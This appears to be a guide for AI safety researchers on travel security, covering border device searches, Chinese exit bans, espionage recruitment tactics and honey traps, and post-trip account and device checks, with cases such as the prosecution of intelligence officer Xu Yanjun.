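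In 2017 a London court convicted Muhammad Rabbani, director of the campaign group Cage, for refusing to give his passwords at Heathrow. He said he was protecting a client's confidential account of torture. The court gave him a conditional discharge, which meant no further punishment if he did not reoffend. In 2023 police arrested Ernest Moret, a French publisher travelling to the London Book Fair, after he refused to unlock his devices. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, later concluded that officers should not have used the power on him.

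Mainland China's newest rules, the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), took effect on 15 September 2026. Immigration officers can require documents and electronic data to check a traveller's identity and reason for travel, and she must cooperate. The text doesn't mention passwords. A foreigner who makes a false statement at the border or in a visa application can be refused entry for one to five years, and whoever wrote her invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. A researcher who plans to attend a workshop should therefore say so, even if a tourist visa looks simpler.

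China's counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, lets state security officers inspect the devices of people they are investigating. Anyone who deliberately obstructs the officers can be detained for up to ten days and fined.

### Basic and advanced searches in the United States

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can search the devices of people entering or leaving the country. Its directive *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), in force since January, lets an officer carry out a basic search without suspecting the traveller of anything. In a basic search, the officer usually scrolls through the phone by hand.

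In an advanced search, the officer connects equipment to copy or analyse a device's contents. This requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation of laws that CBP enforces or a national security concern. Connecting equipment only to get past a password or encryption doesn't count as an advanced search. An officer can therefore try to break into a locked phone without suspecting its owner, as long as he then searches it by hand.

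Officers may not deliberately read information stored only in the cloud. They ask the traveller to disconnect the device from all networks, or do it themselves. If she won't unlock the device, they can keep it, ordinarily for up to five days, though managers can approve longer. CBP must delete any copies within 21 days of the end of the search unless it has grounds to keep them, such as probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime. It can share information it keeps with other law enforcement agencies, including foreign ones.

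US citizens who refuse to unlock their phones at the US border will still get into the country, but visa holders and visa-free visitors may be refused entry. If permanent residents refuse, officials may examine their residence status, according to *US border device search figures and the unlock decision before travel* (2026), from the anoni.net community.

The directive's stated purposes for searches include detecting export-control violations and the "transnational theft of proprietary information". An evaluator legitimately carrying an AI company's test results could at first look like someone stealing them. Officers must treat business information as confidential, but they can still read it. In December 2025 Wilmer Chavarria, a school superintendent from Vermont, sued the government over a search at Houston's airport. He says agents pressed him for his passwords, promised not to look at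 student data and then searched his devices out of his sight, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025).

American courts disagree about how much suspicion a search requires. Among the regional federal appeals courts, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits require reasonable suspicion for forensic searches, while the Eleventh does not. On 17 September 2026 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled that officers need neither a warrant nor any suspicion to search a phone by hand. One judge agreed with the outcome but objected to that broad conclusion.

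George Anibowei, an immigration lawyer and US citizen whose phone officers have searched at least five times, has asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. In *Anibowei v. Blanche Petition for Certiorari* (2026), his lawyers rely on *Riley v. California*, the 2014 ruling that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. They argue that phones are just as private at the border, and that the reasons for searching luggage, such as finding smuggled goods, barely apply to data. CBP answers that travellers should expect less privacy at a border, and that a country has an especially strong interest in controlling what crosses it.

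### How likely a US search is

CBP searched 33,296 devices in fiscal 2018 and 55,318 in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. In the next nine months it searched 52,080, up from 39,251 in the same period a year earlier, according to figures that CBC News obtained and UA.News reported in *Device searches at US border rise by more than 32%*. Of the 52,080 searches, 47,517 were basic and 4,564 were advanced. The fiscal 2026 total will almost certainly set a record, since about 3,200 more searches would take it past the 2025 total.

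The chance of a search on any one entry is still very small. CBP processed about 419 million travellers in fiscal 2025, so it searched roughly one in 7,600, or 0.013%. If a traveller's chance of a search is *p* each time she enters, her chance of at least one search over *n* entries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the average chance of 0.013% per entry, a traveler who enters six times a year for ten years has about a 0.8% chance of being searched at least once. If her nationality or past travel raises her chance to 2% per entry, she has about a 70% chance of at least one search over the same 60 entries.

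Researchers cannot look up their own chance of a search, *p*. The average includes commuters who cross from Canada or Mexico every day, and officers clear most travellers at the first desk. *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, a guide for Chinese companies from the law firm Steptoe, reports that CBP sent about 3% of travellers for further inspection in fiscal 2025. If all device searches took place during further inspection, about one in 230 of the people sent there had a device searched. Non-citizens accounted for about 75% of device searches.

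An average can hide a small group of travellers who are much more likely to be searched. Suppose that 100 of every million entries are by people whom officers have flagged, and that officers search half of them. If they also search 82 of the other 999,900, the average is still 0.013%, but a flagged traveller has a 50% chance of being searched on each entry. These numbers are invented, but Anibowei's experience suggests that such people probably exist. At the average rate, someone who entered 100 times would have about a three-in-a-trillion chance of being searched five or more times.

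The formula also assumes that each entry is independent of the last. If officers searched a researcher because of a record in a database, they will probably see that record next time. After one unexplained search, she should plan for another on every trip.

### Scientists refused entry

In April 2026, CBP refused entry to about 20 Chinese scholars who had flown to Seattle for an academic conference, according to China's foreign ministry. Reuters' *China issues US safety alert over malicious questioning at border* (2026) reported that the ministry said the scholars held valid visas and advised Chinese citizens to avoid the airport. CBP had not given its account when the Associated Press' *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport* (2026) was published, so the reason isn't known, but random selection is unlikely to have picked about 20 people going to the same event.

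In March 2025 officers turned back a French space scientist who had landed in Houston for a conference. France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, said the officers had found messages on his phone criticising the Trump administration's science policy. The Department of Homeland Security denied that politics was the reason and said he was carrying confidential information from Los Alamos National Laboratory in breach of a non-disclosure agreement.

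Either explanation matters to AI safety researchers, who often discuss government policy in private messages and sign non-disclosure agreements. A valid visa doesn't guarantee entry, so a conference that depends on foreign speakers should have a video link ready. The organisers can write a letter giving the event's title, dates and sponsor, which a speaker can show to an officer who asks about a workshop on "deceptive models".

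### Bans on leaving China

China can bar foreigners from leaving the country. Its 2012 exit and entry law allows this for suspects in criminal cases and, if a court orders it, for people involved in unresolved civil cases. Many bans have arisen from business disputes, and some people learn of them only at the airport.

In July 2025, the bank Wells Fargo suspended travel to China after the authorities stopped one of its managing directors, Chenyue Mao, from leaving. China's foreign ministry said she was involved in a criminal case. The same month, American newspapers reported that a US Commerce Department employee visiting family in China had been unable to leave for months after failing to disclose his government job on his visa application. Researchers at government testing bodies should therefore check how their visa forms describe their employer.

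The September 2026 regulation adds a technology-related ban on leaving that applies only to Chinese citizens. Ministries can stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken rules on export controls or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, note that the regulation sets no fixed term for this ban. A ban for crimes abroad that endanger national security lasts six months to three years from the person's return.

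Song and Guan read the rule as requiring an actual violation, which would mean officials can't bar someone merely for working in AI or for a particular company. They still advise AI developers to take particular care, and suggest companies check whether remote access or even a conversation abroad could count as a transfer. The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of the technology ban by 6 November.

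The rule covers Chinese citizens who live abroad, including a safety researcher with a US green card who goes home to see her parents. A researcher who has become an American citizen is in a different position, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality and treats people who settle abroad and take another citizenship as having lost their Chinese one. Song and Guan advise these people to cancel their old household registration and identity documents. Officials can now compare databases more easily, and inconsistent records may raise questions about which identity a traveller is using.

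### China's controls on its own AI researchers

In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and to brief officials afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February.

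By May 2026 this advice had become a requirement for some people. Certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms needed approval before any trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Chinese officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. In September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives began to need approval too, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry didn't respond to either. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people need approval.

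In March 2026, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the Singapore-based founders of the Chinese AI start-up Manus, were summoned to Beijing for a meeting with China's economic planning agency about Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company, which had moved to Singapore. Officials questioned Xiao, the chief executive, and Ji, the chief scientist, about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. They could still travel within the country, and no charges had been brought. The government later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

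Beijing restricts travel mainly to prevent leaks. The consultancy Trivium, quoted in the Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), saw the new travel rules as a further sign that Beijing is determined to keep important technology and expertise in the country. Chinese officials also feared in 2025 that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. They had in mind Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the telecoms company Huawei, whom Canada arrested at Washington's request in December 2018 and who couldn't go home until September 2021. Her case shows that a trip to a US ally can lead to arrest on American charges, though not that an AI researcher would be detained for their research, since American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran.

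Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) says the new regulation gives officials more discretion to arbitrarily bar people from leaving and violates the right to leave one's country. Officials must normally tell people in writing why they can't leave and how to appeal, but they can skip this if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A technology case could easily fall under that exception.

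The controls may also harm the industry they are meant to protect. Bloomberg noted that ambitious engineers may have to decide earlier in their careers whether to stay in China or go abroad, before they become important enough to need permission. Requiring approval for families probably discourages people from emigrating, but it gives talented graduates another reason not to join a prominent Chinese lab.

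Safety work suffers too, because the people whose views matter most in talks between China and the West are often the most likely to need approval to travel. Foreign organisers can help by inviting Chinese speakers months ahead and not announcing their names until they have permission. If a speaker withdraws, organisers shouldn't press her for an explanation, because she may not be able to give one safely. An email urging her to come anyway could also cause trouble if officials read it.

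### Before the trip

Most of the useful precautions come before departure. Refusing a lawful demand for a password is a crime in Hong Kong and Britain, and in the United States a visitor who refuses can be denied entry. A traveller should therefore carry only what she is willing to let an officer read.

The route also matters. An evaluator flying from London to Sydney can choose a connection that avoids Hong Kong, though changing planes in Singapore puts her under Singapore's laws. US officers inspect passengers at some foreign airports before they board, so a traveler to Boston may be searched in Dublin. Steptoe suggests looking for US airports with less reported scrutiny, but CBP doesn't publish figures by airport, so this advice relies largely on anecdotes. A direct flight is more reliable because it reduces the number of borders.

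A researcher should log out of every work account before she lands. Lehigh advises travellers to Hong Kong to keep their data in the cloud rather than on the device, but this protects the data only if the device can't open it. The safest arrangement is for her employer to suspend her account until she reaches her hotel. Then, if an officer asks her to open the account, she can truthfully say that she can't.

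Removing files that a trip doesn't need is ordinary good practice, unless the researcher has a legal duty to keep them, but deleting them after an officer has asked for the device may be obstruction. In August 2026 The New York Times reported that prosecutors had charged an American, Samuel Turnick, with felony obstruction after he gave officers at Atlanta's airport a password that erased his phone. Steptoe warns against hidden partitions that show different files depending on the password. An employer should get advice from a lawyer in the country concerned before remotely wiping a device that officers are holding.

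The emergency number she carries on paper should be one that someone will answer at any hour. With it she should keep:

- the number of a lawyer at her destination
- her consulate's number
- her host's name and number, with the invitation letter
- a short statement from her employer that she is authorised to carry its confidential business material, if she has any

She should also agree on a time to call after she lands. If she misses it, her contact can ring the host and the airline, then the consulate.

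### If an officer takes a device or refuses passage

An officer will usually start by asking what the traveller does and why she is there. METR gives its staff standard replies for curious strangers, but these aren't enough for an officer, because evasiveness can look suspicious and a false answer can be a crime. She can say, "I test AI systems for safety, and I'm here to speak at this conference." If he asks which companies she works with, she can say that her contracts are confidential and show him the letter.

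If the officer asks for the phone, the researcher can politely ask whether he is requesting access or ordering it. If she decides to unlock it, she should type the passcode herself and tell him about any confidential or legally privileged material before he starts the search. She can ask to stay in the room. In the United States the directive generally allows this, though it doesn't guarantee that she can watch the screen.

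In the United States, an officer who keeps a researcher's device to continue a search must give her a receipt, Form 6051D. In any country, she should ask for a receipt and write down the officer's name, the time, and whether the device was unlocked. Then she should call her employer from another phone so that it can cancel the device's access to her accounts. If officers return the device, she should treat it like any other that has been out of her control.

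A visitor refused entry to the United States can ask to withdraw her application to enter and go home voluntarily. Officers don't have to agree, but a formal removal order can bar her from returning for five years, so it is worth asking. She may not get to speak to a lawyer, so she should get legal advice before the trip.

If officers in China stop a researcher from leaving, they may only be carrying out another authority's decision. Song and Guan advise asking which authority made the decision, what its factual and legal grounds are, how long the ban lasts, and how to challenge it. She should then call a local lawyer, her consulate and her employer. Consular staff can visit her, suggest lawyers and raise the case with officials, but they can't overrule the ban. If she is a Chinese citizen or entered on a Chinese passport, a foreign consulate may not get access to her.

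A researcher who is barred from leaving a country shouldn't sign anything she can't read. She also shouldn't try to leave by another crossing or on a second passport, since illegal exit is an offence that can lead to detention. Her employer should immediately suspend her access to sensitive systems, because anyone stuck in a foreign country for months is open to pressure. It should explain that this protects her too, since she can't be forced to open systems she can't access. It should also keep paying her salary and cover her legal costs.

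## Handling approaches at conferences, in hotels and online

An evaluator who travels with an almost empty laptop will still spend several days talking to strangers, because that is the purpose of the trip. Nearly all of them will have no hidden motive. An intelligence collector will look the same at first, because recruitment usually starts as ordinary professional contact and may take months to reach a request she would refuse.

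### How a recruitment runs

James Olson, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, explained the process to a jury in Cincinnati in 2021, at the trial of a Chinese intelligence officer. He called it the "recruitment cycle" and said all intelligence services go through the same steps, according to the federal appeals court's ruling in the case, *United States v. Xu* (6th Cir. 2024).

A collector first picks someone who has or can get what his government wants. Then he learns about her work, family, money and disappointments, and finds a pretext to meet her. Once they are friendly, he pays her for something harmless, such as a short paper based on published research. The payment gets her used to working for him, and she may not want to explain it to her employer. After that he asks for something confidential, often something minor, to see how she reacts.

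In Engelsberg Ideas' *A short history of the honey trap* (2026), the former CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos lists money, ideology, coercion and ego as the main motives that recruiters exploit. Ideology may work unusually well on safety researchers because many of them believe that sharing safety work with a rival country makes everyone safer, and a recruiter can claim to share that belief.

Four common kinds of contact can serve every step:

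| Contact | Choosing her and learning about her | Building a relationship | Small paid favour | Real request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to speak | Her CV and proposed topic show what she knows | Several days of meals with attentive hosts | Travel costs and a speaking fee | Questions that go beyond her slides, then a second visit |
| Consulting work | A screening call about her experience | Regular assignments from one friendly client | A fee for summarising public research | A paper that needs unpublished detail |
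| Job offer | Interviews about her current projects | Calls with a future boss who admires her work | A paid trial task, or a flight to see the office | Proof of skill that only her employer's material can supply |
| Online contact | Her profile, her connections and how readily she replies | Months of friendly messages | A gift, or payment for a quick review | A file, or a meeting in another country |

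Everything before the last column also happens in a normal career, so a researcher can't avoid it without giving up much of her work.

Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, has warned that foreign officers use AI-generated personas and online consulting companies to approach Americans. Steptoe reports that the companies first commission a research paper or policy analysis and later ask for classified or proprietary information. A policy researcher at a small nonprofit may write such papers for a living, so the first assignment would seem normal to her.

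Job offers are useful to intelligence collectors because people rarely tell their employer that they are looking for another job. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding's talks with the Chinese start-up began within weeks of his first thefts from Google, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). That timing doesn't prove that the offer prompted the copying. Ding also applied to a Chinese government talent programme. The Justice Department said such programmes offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds or lab space in return for bringing their knowledge to China.

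### A conversation over coffee

Elicitation can be hard to notice while it is happening. In this invented example, the evaluator has just given her talk in Singapore, and a man with a start-up's name on his badge joins her at the coffee table. He tells her hers was the only talk all day to admit what doesn't work, and she thanks him. He complains that his team can't hire anyone before Christmas and says he envies people who get a quiet December. "I wish," she says. "We're flat out until the 20th." He says at least companies give outside testers plenty of notice these days. "You'd think so," she says. "We got six days last time." He groans in sympathy, tells her something mildly embarrassing about his own company, and goes to refill his cup.

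He hasn't asked her any questions. His compliment encouraged her to be frank, and his two wrong assumptions prompted her to correct him. He now knows that her organisation is busy with something until about 20 December and that a company recently gave it six days' notice. If he has also heard that one of her organisation's partners plans to launch a model in January, he can guess which model she is testing.

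He may also be a bored founder making small talk. She can't tell which, but the same answer suits both. She can say, "December's always busy. What are you hiring for?" This is friendly and true, and it moves the conversation to his work. A founder will happily talk about hiring, but if he keeps returning to her schedule, she can go and find a colleague.

### The engineer and the invitation from Nanjing

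Xu Yanjun, the defendant at the Cincinnati trial, joined China's Ministry of State Security in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial branch, where he collected foreign aviation technology. From 2013 he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China, paid their travel costs and gave them additional money. He often used the name Qu Hui and claimed to be a director of a provincial science association.

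Xu generally chose people with connections to China. He gave Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, the names of at least nine people in America to try to recruit, and Ji sent back background reports, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation who specialised in fan blades for jet engines received a LinkedIn message from a man calling himself Chen Feng. Chen claimed to run the international exchange office at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and invited the engineer to speak there. The engineer agreed to give a talk in May, during a trip to see his family. He told Chen that he couldn't discuss his work at GE or share its confidential information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before he left, he copied five of the company's export-controlled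 training files to his own computer without permission.

In Nanjing, Chen introduced the engineer to "Qu Hui". After the talk, Chen gave the engineer $3,500 for his travel and the presentation, which the engineer understood had come from Xu. Xu then invited him back to give more talks.

Local aviation experts helped Xu with these visits. They met him beforehand to learn which technology he wanted, then met the foreign guest, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. A visiting speaker could not easily have known that the friendly engineers in the room had prepared this way. The Justice Department also said that Xu worked with other officers to hack or copy computers in guests' hotel rooms while the ministry took the guests to dinner.

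The FBI interviewed the engineer in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. From then on the FBI controlled his side of the correspondence. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information, and with GE's help the FBI sent him a two-page document with a confidentiality warning. In February Xu asked for a directory of every file on the engineer's work computer and sent instructions for making one. He also warned the engineer not to use his GE email for sensitive material.

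The engineer told Xu he had to travel to Europe for work that spring. Xu agreed to meet him there and asked him to bring the computer and a portable drive with the files copied onto it. Xu suggested a coffee shop where GE colleagues wouldn't see them. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018 at the FBI's request. He was carrying blank memory cards, a card reader and $7,000 in envelopes. Officers also found photographs of the engineer and his family and a page of handwritten questions about fan blades. Someone remotely wiped one of the seized phones.

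A jury convicted Xu on all counts in November 2021 (Justice Department, *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*). A judge sentenced him to 20 years, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in July 2024. In November 2024, President Biden granted him clemency in an exchange that brought home three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

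The FBI was managing the engineer's replies in 2018, so the messages from that year show what Xu was willing to ask for, but not whether the engineer would have complied. The earlier part of the case is more useful to a traveller. The engineer set a clear limit at the start, and Xu waited. GE could have warned the engineer or sent someone with him, but it didn't know about the trip.

Such invitations cost little compared with what they might yield, which also helps explain why a state would issue many at once. The first visit cost Xu's side $3,500 and some hospitality. The sentencing judge put the loss Xu intended to cause at about $50 million, on the cautious assumption that a Chinese rival would take 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year.

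### Approaches to AI companies' staff

No comparable court record exists for AI safety. The most detailed account of an approach to someone working on AI comes from the New York Times investigation of December 2026, which drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. Early that year, a woman started talking to an engineer from Google's AI division at an Equinox gym in New York. She said she came from a small California town near the one where he grew up and, according to Key4biz, that she shared his love of climbing. He turned down dinner but met her again the next day near his hotel. He felt something was off and reported it to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy.

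The story fits the early steps of a recruitment well, because the engineer was away from home and someone could have found the engineer's home town and hobby on social media in a few minutes. But Google hasn't published its reasons for suspecting the woman, and two climbers from the same part of California could meet in a New York gym by chance.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google issued advice to staff in 2026. It ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to Prokerala. OpenAI's training also covers people who offer money or eavesdrop in cafés, as Mint reported. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case someone has recruited the cleaners to spy.

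The companies are also spending heavily on securing their own buildings, but this doesn't protect employees at conferences in other cities. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, added turnstiles and "tented spaces" to its offices, and separated public meeting rooms from private ones. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta bars other employees from the building that houses its most advanced AI lab, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report on these measures. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that people have applied for jobs there under false identities, and warned that states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

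The case against the Russian man accused of following a Palantir employee gives a better idea of what she might face there. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu for stalking and for acting as a Russian agent, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Prosecutors say his handlers recruited him through Telegram and sent him after the company because Ukraine uses its software. He allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop near the office. His handlers also told him to set up his own computer nearby so they could try to collect information from people around it, as CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* reports.

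Prosecutors say D'iu followed a female employee's car for nearly 30 miles on 3 September, until she called the police. He said he had wanted to ask her on a date. FBI agents later found ten handwritten addresses, at least five of them linked to employees' homes. His notebook also had profiles of staff covering their relatives, education, and apparent strengths and weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Reveals Chilling Alleged Russian Spy Plot Targeting Palantir Staff*. If the charges are true, the notebook is a rare example of how a collector studies his targets. He has not been convicted, and the alleged motive was a war, so his case is little evidence of how often anyone targets AI researchers.

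### How far to believe the honey-trap stories

Much of the evidence about seduction comes from anonymous sources and people who sell protection against it. The Google security employee estimated that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year, with many involving AI staff, but the increase may partly reflect the company's own warnings. If training led employees to report two in five suspicious approaches instead of one in five, the count would double even if the number of approaches stayed the same.

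Randy Watt, whose firm carries out security assessments for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," but he gave no figures. Another expert in the same article runs a start-up that detects insider risk, and a third has invested in it. An earlier Times of London report on "sex warfare" relied heavily on James Mulvenon, whose employer sells risk assessments to companies that invest in China. His own evidence was a series of LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women and an attempt by two women to enter a conference in Virginia without credentials, according to Ynet's *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*. These people may well see incidents that nobody else does, but their commercial interest in the subject is a reason to ask for numbers.

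In *If You're a Tech Worker With an Attractive Girlfriend*, a 2025 article for the news site Futurism, Wilkins argued that honey traps backed by good evidence are rare and that it was often unclear whether the Times of London's sources had facts or hunches. He quoted Amanda Ohlke of the International Spy Museum in Washington, who said that no official data exist.

In the most famous recent case, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman the United States says is a Chinese spy, according to *What's a Honey Trap?* (Langfitt, 2026). Huang told congressional leaders that he didn't believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Nvidia reinstated him later that month. Nobody has said publicly what secrets she obtained, if any.

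Intelligence services do have a history of using sex. Polymeropoulos recounts how the KGB, the Soviet security service, photographed John Vassall, a British embassy employee in Moscow, with men in the 1950s and blackmailed him into handing over documents. East Germany sent male "Romeos" to seduce West German secretaries. Training offers limited protection. An FBI supervisor had a long affair with Katrina Leung, an informant whom the bureau came to suspect of working for China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How China created a spy network in California. 'They will try anything'* (2026).

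Blackmail seems to be the least useful form of honey trap. Polymeropoulos says many former officers think it produces poor long-term agents. The American Conservative's *Nvidia CEO Found Out About Honey Traps the Hard Way*, an opinion article, agrees and adds that keeping the relationship going usually works better. Seduction is then one more way to build rapport, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Truth About Honey Traps* also argues. An attentive boyfriend's questions about work may sound no different from a friend's.

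Honey traps aimed at AI staff are therefore plausible, but nobody knows how common they are. There is far better evidence for approaches that begin with offers of paid talks or consulting work, so a researcher with one hour to prepare should spend most of it on those.

### Keeping single men at home

The New York Times found that some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. This idea rests on the weak assumptions that collectors mostly use women to seduce men and that single men are the easiest to seduce. The Romeos targeted women, and the KGB used men against Vassall. In a story that OpenAI tells its own staff, spies in Russia send a US diplomat a blonde woman with champagne, then a redhead, and finally a young man. If the aim is blackmail, a married employee has more to hide.

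Even if single men did face twice the risk, barring them from conference trips would achieve little. Suppose a company's staff make 200 conference trips abroad a year, 60 of them by single men, and the chance of a honey trap is 2% on a single man's trip and 1% on anyone else's. The company would expect 2.6 attempts a year, or 2.0 if other employees took over all 60 trips. It would be excluding a whole group of staff to prevent about one attempt every 20 months, and most of those attempts would probably have failed anyway. These figures are invented, and they overstate the rule's benefit.

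If employers barred single men from work trips, those men would lose talks, contacts and perhaps promotions. Their colleagues would have to travel more, and everyone would have to tell their employer about their private lives. The rule would probably be illegal in California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state bans employment discrimination by sex and by marital status.

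The thinking behind the rule also harms people who aren't subject to it. If companies teach men that an attractive young Chinese woman at a conference is probably a spy, the men will avoid Chinese women who have come to present their research. Victor Shih, who directs a China research centre at the University of California San Diego, told the Los Angeles Times that companies had been far too lax, but that a "witch hunt" could drive innocent scientists to China. He recommends strict company rules that don't depend on race or nationality.

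A fairer rule would depend on what a traveller knows and can access. For example, a company could require anyone with recent knowledge of an unreleased model to travel with a colleague, get a briefing, and report any new contact who keeps asking about work. A married woman and a single man on the same project would get the same treatment. The company should also promise that no one will lose their next trip for reporting an approach.

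### What to do about an approach

A researcher should tell her employer about any paid invitation before she accepts it, even if she plans to combine the trip with a family visit. Her employer can then handle the money. "My organisation deals with fees, so I'll copy them in" is a normal reply that a genuine host will accept. Ynet reported that a biotech executive who won $50,000 in a Chinese start-up contest thought it very strange that the organisers sent the money to his personal account instead of his company's. If the fee seems too high for the work, she can decline it and still give the talk.

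Checking that an institution exists isn't enough, since the university in Nanjing was real and Xu coordinated visits with people there. The researcher should find the inviting office's number herself, then call and ask whether this person sent the invitation. Someone there could falsely confirm it, so she should also ask earlier speakers about who met them, who paid and what they were asked. An online recruiter or consultant should be able to name a client and join a call with her employer's lawyer. If he won't, she can decline without finding out who he is.

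A researcher at a conference is there to meet people, so she can't simply avoid strangers. She can hold her meetings in the conference venue, the hotel lobby or a busy café, preferably one she picks herself, and suggest one of these if someone proposes a room or a private apartment. Keeping her laptop with her matters most when she is invited to dinner, because her hosts know exactly when her room will be empty.

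She can handle most questions about her work with her approved answers and posted slides. If someone keeps asking, she can turn the conversation back to them by saying, "I don't talk about current projects, but I'd love to hear about yours." People who enjoy her company will keep talking to her. Requests for secrecy are much more suspicious than curiosity. A host who asks her to use a private email address, or to meet where her colleagues won't see them, is asking her to hide something from her employer, whatever reason he gives.

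Employers should not forbid romance on a trip. A researcher who meets someone she likes can avoid talking about work, keep her phone with her, and tell one trusted colleague whom she is seeing and where. If the new partner later threatens to expose the relationship, she should hand over nothing and call her employer that night, because the threat loses most of its force once her employer knows.

Travelling in pairs makes nearly all of this easier. A colleague can interrupt a conversation that has gone on too long, look after a laptop, and notice that a different stranger asked him the same question an hour earlier. A nonprofit that can't afford a second ticket can ask an attendee from another organisation to check in with its researcher each evening, which doesn't require sharing anything confidential.

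Chinese researchers travelling to Western conferences can use the same precautions, since Olson testified that the CIA uses the same cycle. Their hosts can help by avoiding anything that looks like recruitment. Hosts should put payments in writing, invite more than one person to dinner, and never suggest that a guest keep a meeting secret from her institution.

A traveller of any nationality should tell a colleague about an odd contact the same day, while she remembers the details. "Someone knew my home town and turned up twice" is enough to report. The Google engineer knew little more than that when he spoke to his security team.

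## Reporting contacts and checking devices after the trip

The evaluator flies home from Singapore with a loaner laptop and a pile of business cards. She is slightly worried about the man at the coffee table, whom she told about a busy December and a company that had given her team only six days' notice. She remembers the conversation best now, and some of the login records that could reveal an intruder in her accounts will disappear within about a month.

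### The first month home

She should write down her contacts on the plane, not in the hotel the night before, if officers at the airport might read her notes, because the notes may name a local colleague. For each contact she needs the person's name and employer, the date and place, what they asked and what they suggested doing next. The most useful part is what she said herself, as close to word for word as she can remember. If she writes "I said a company once gave us six days' notice", her employer can warn that company, but it can't act on "chatted about workload". She should leave out the names of unreleased models, because a file of everything travellers have let slip would be worth stealing.

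Fees and gifts belong in the notes too. *Safeguarding Academia*, a 2025 guide from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, explains that joining a foreign talent programme isn't in itself illegal, but failing to disclose it may be. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department, of lying to federal authorities about his part in one and of not reporting income from a university in Wuhan. A speaking fee is a much smaller matter, but American research grants often come with disclosure rules. In December 2024 one US university paid more than $700,000 because it hadn't disclosed that a researcher with NASA funding was also funded by a foreign government.

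On her first day back, a traveler should hand in her loaner laptop without connecting it to the office network, so that her employer can wipe it. If she took her own laptop, she can wipe it and restore the backup she made before the trip. U15 and Universities Canada also advise having conference gifts scanned before use, though it is easier to throw away a free USB drive. They recommend treating a laptop as compromised if its owner had to plug in someone else's drive to give her talk.

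If something odd happened to a device, nobody should wipe it yet, because wiping destroys the evidence. The traveler should put it in flight mode, stop using it, and ask whoever will examine it what to do next.

She should then change the passwords she used abroad, starting with email, because anyone who controls her email can reset her other passwords. She should do this from a different device, since malware on the laptop she took could record the new ones. A new password doesn't always end open sessions, so she should also use the option to sign out everywhere.

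Next she should review each account's recent activity. Logins while she was flying or asleep are suspicious. A login from an unexpected country may be her own, because a VPN can make her appear to be elsewhere. She should also look for forwarding rules that copy her mail elsewhere, connected apps she doesn't recognise, and a recovery address that isn't hers. Her employer should restore her access to the unreleased model only after all this is done.

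The last step is a short debrief with whoever handles security, even if nothing seems wrong. A second debrief a month later is worthwhile because recruitment often continues online. The main question then is whether anyone the traveler met has written since, and what they wanted.

### What a device check can and cannot find

Apple sends threat notifications to people it believes have been individually targeted with government-grade spyware. The notifications arrive by email and message, and also appear when the recipient logs in to her Apple account. Apple doesn't explain what triggered a notification, and says it has high confidence in them but can't be completely certain. It never asks the recipient to click a link, install an app or give a password in a notification, so she should ignore any links and check by logging in to her account herself. Google sends similar warnings about state-backed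 attacks on Google accounts.

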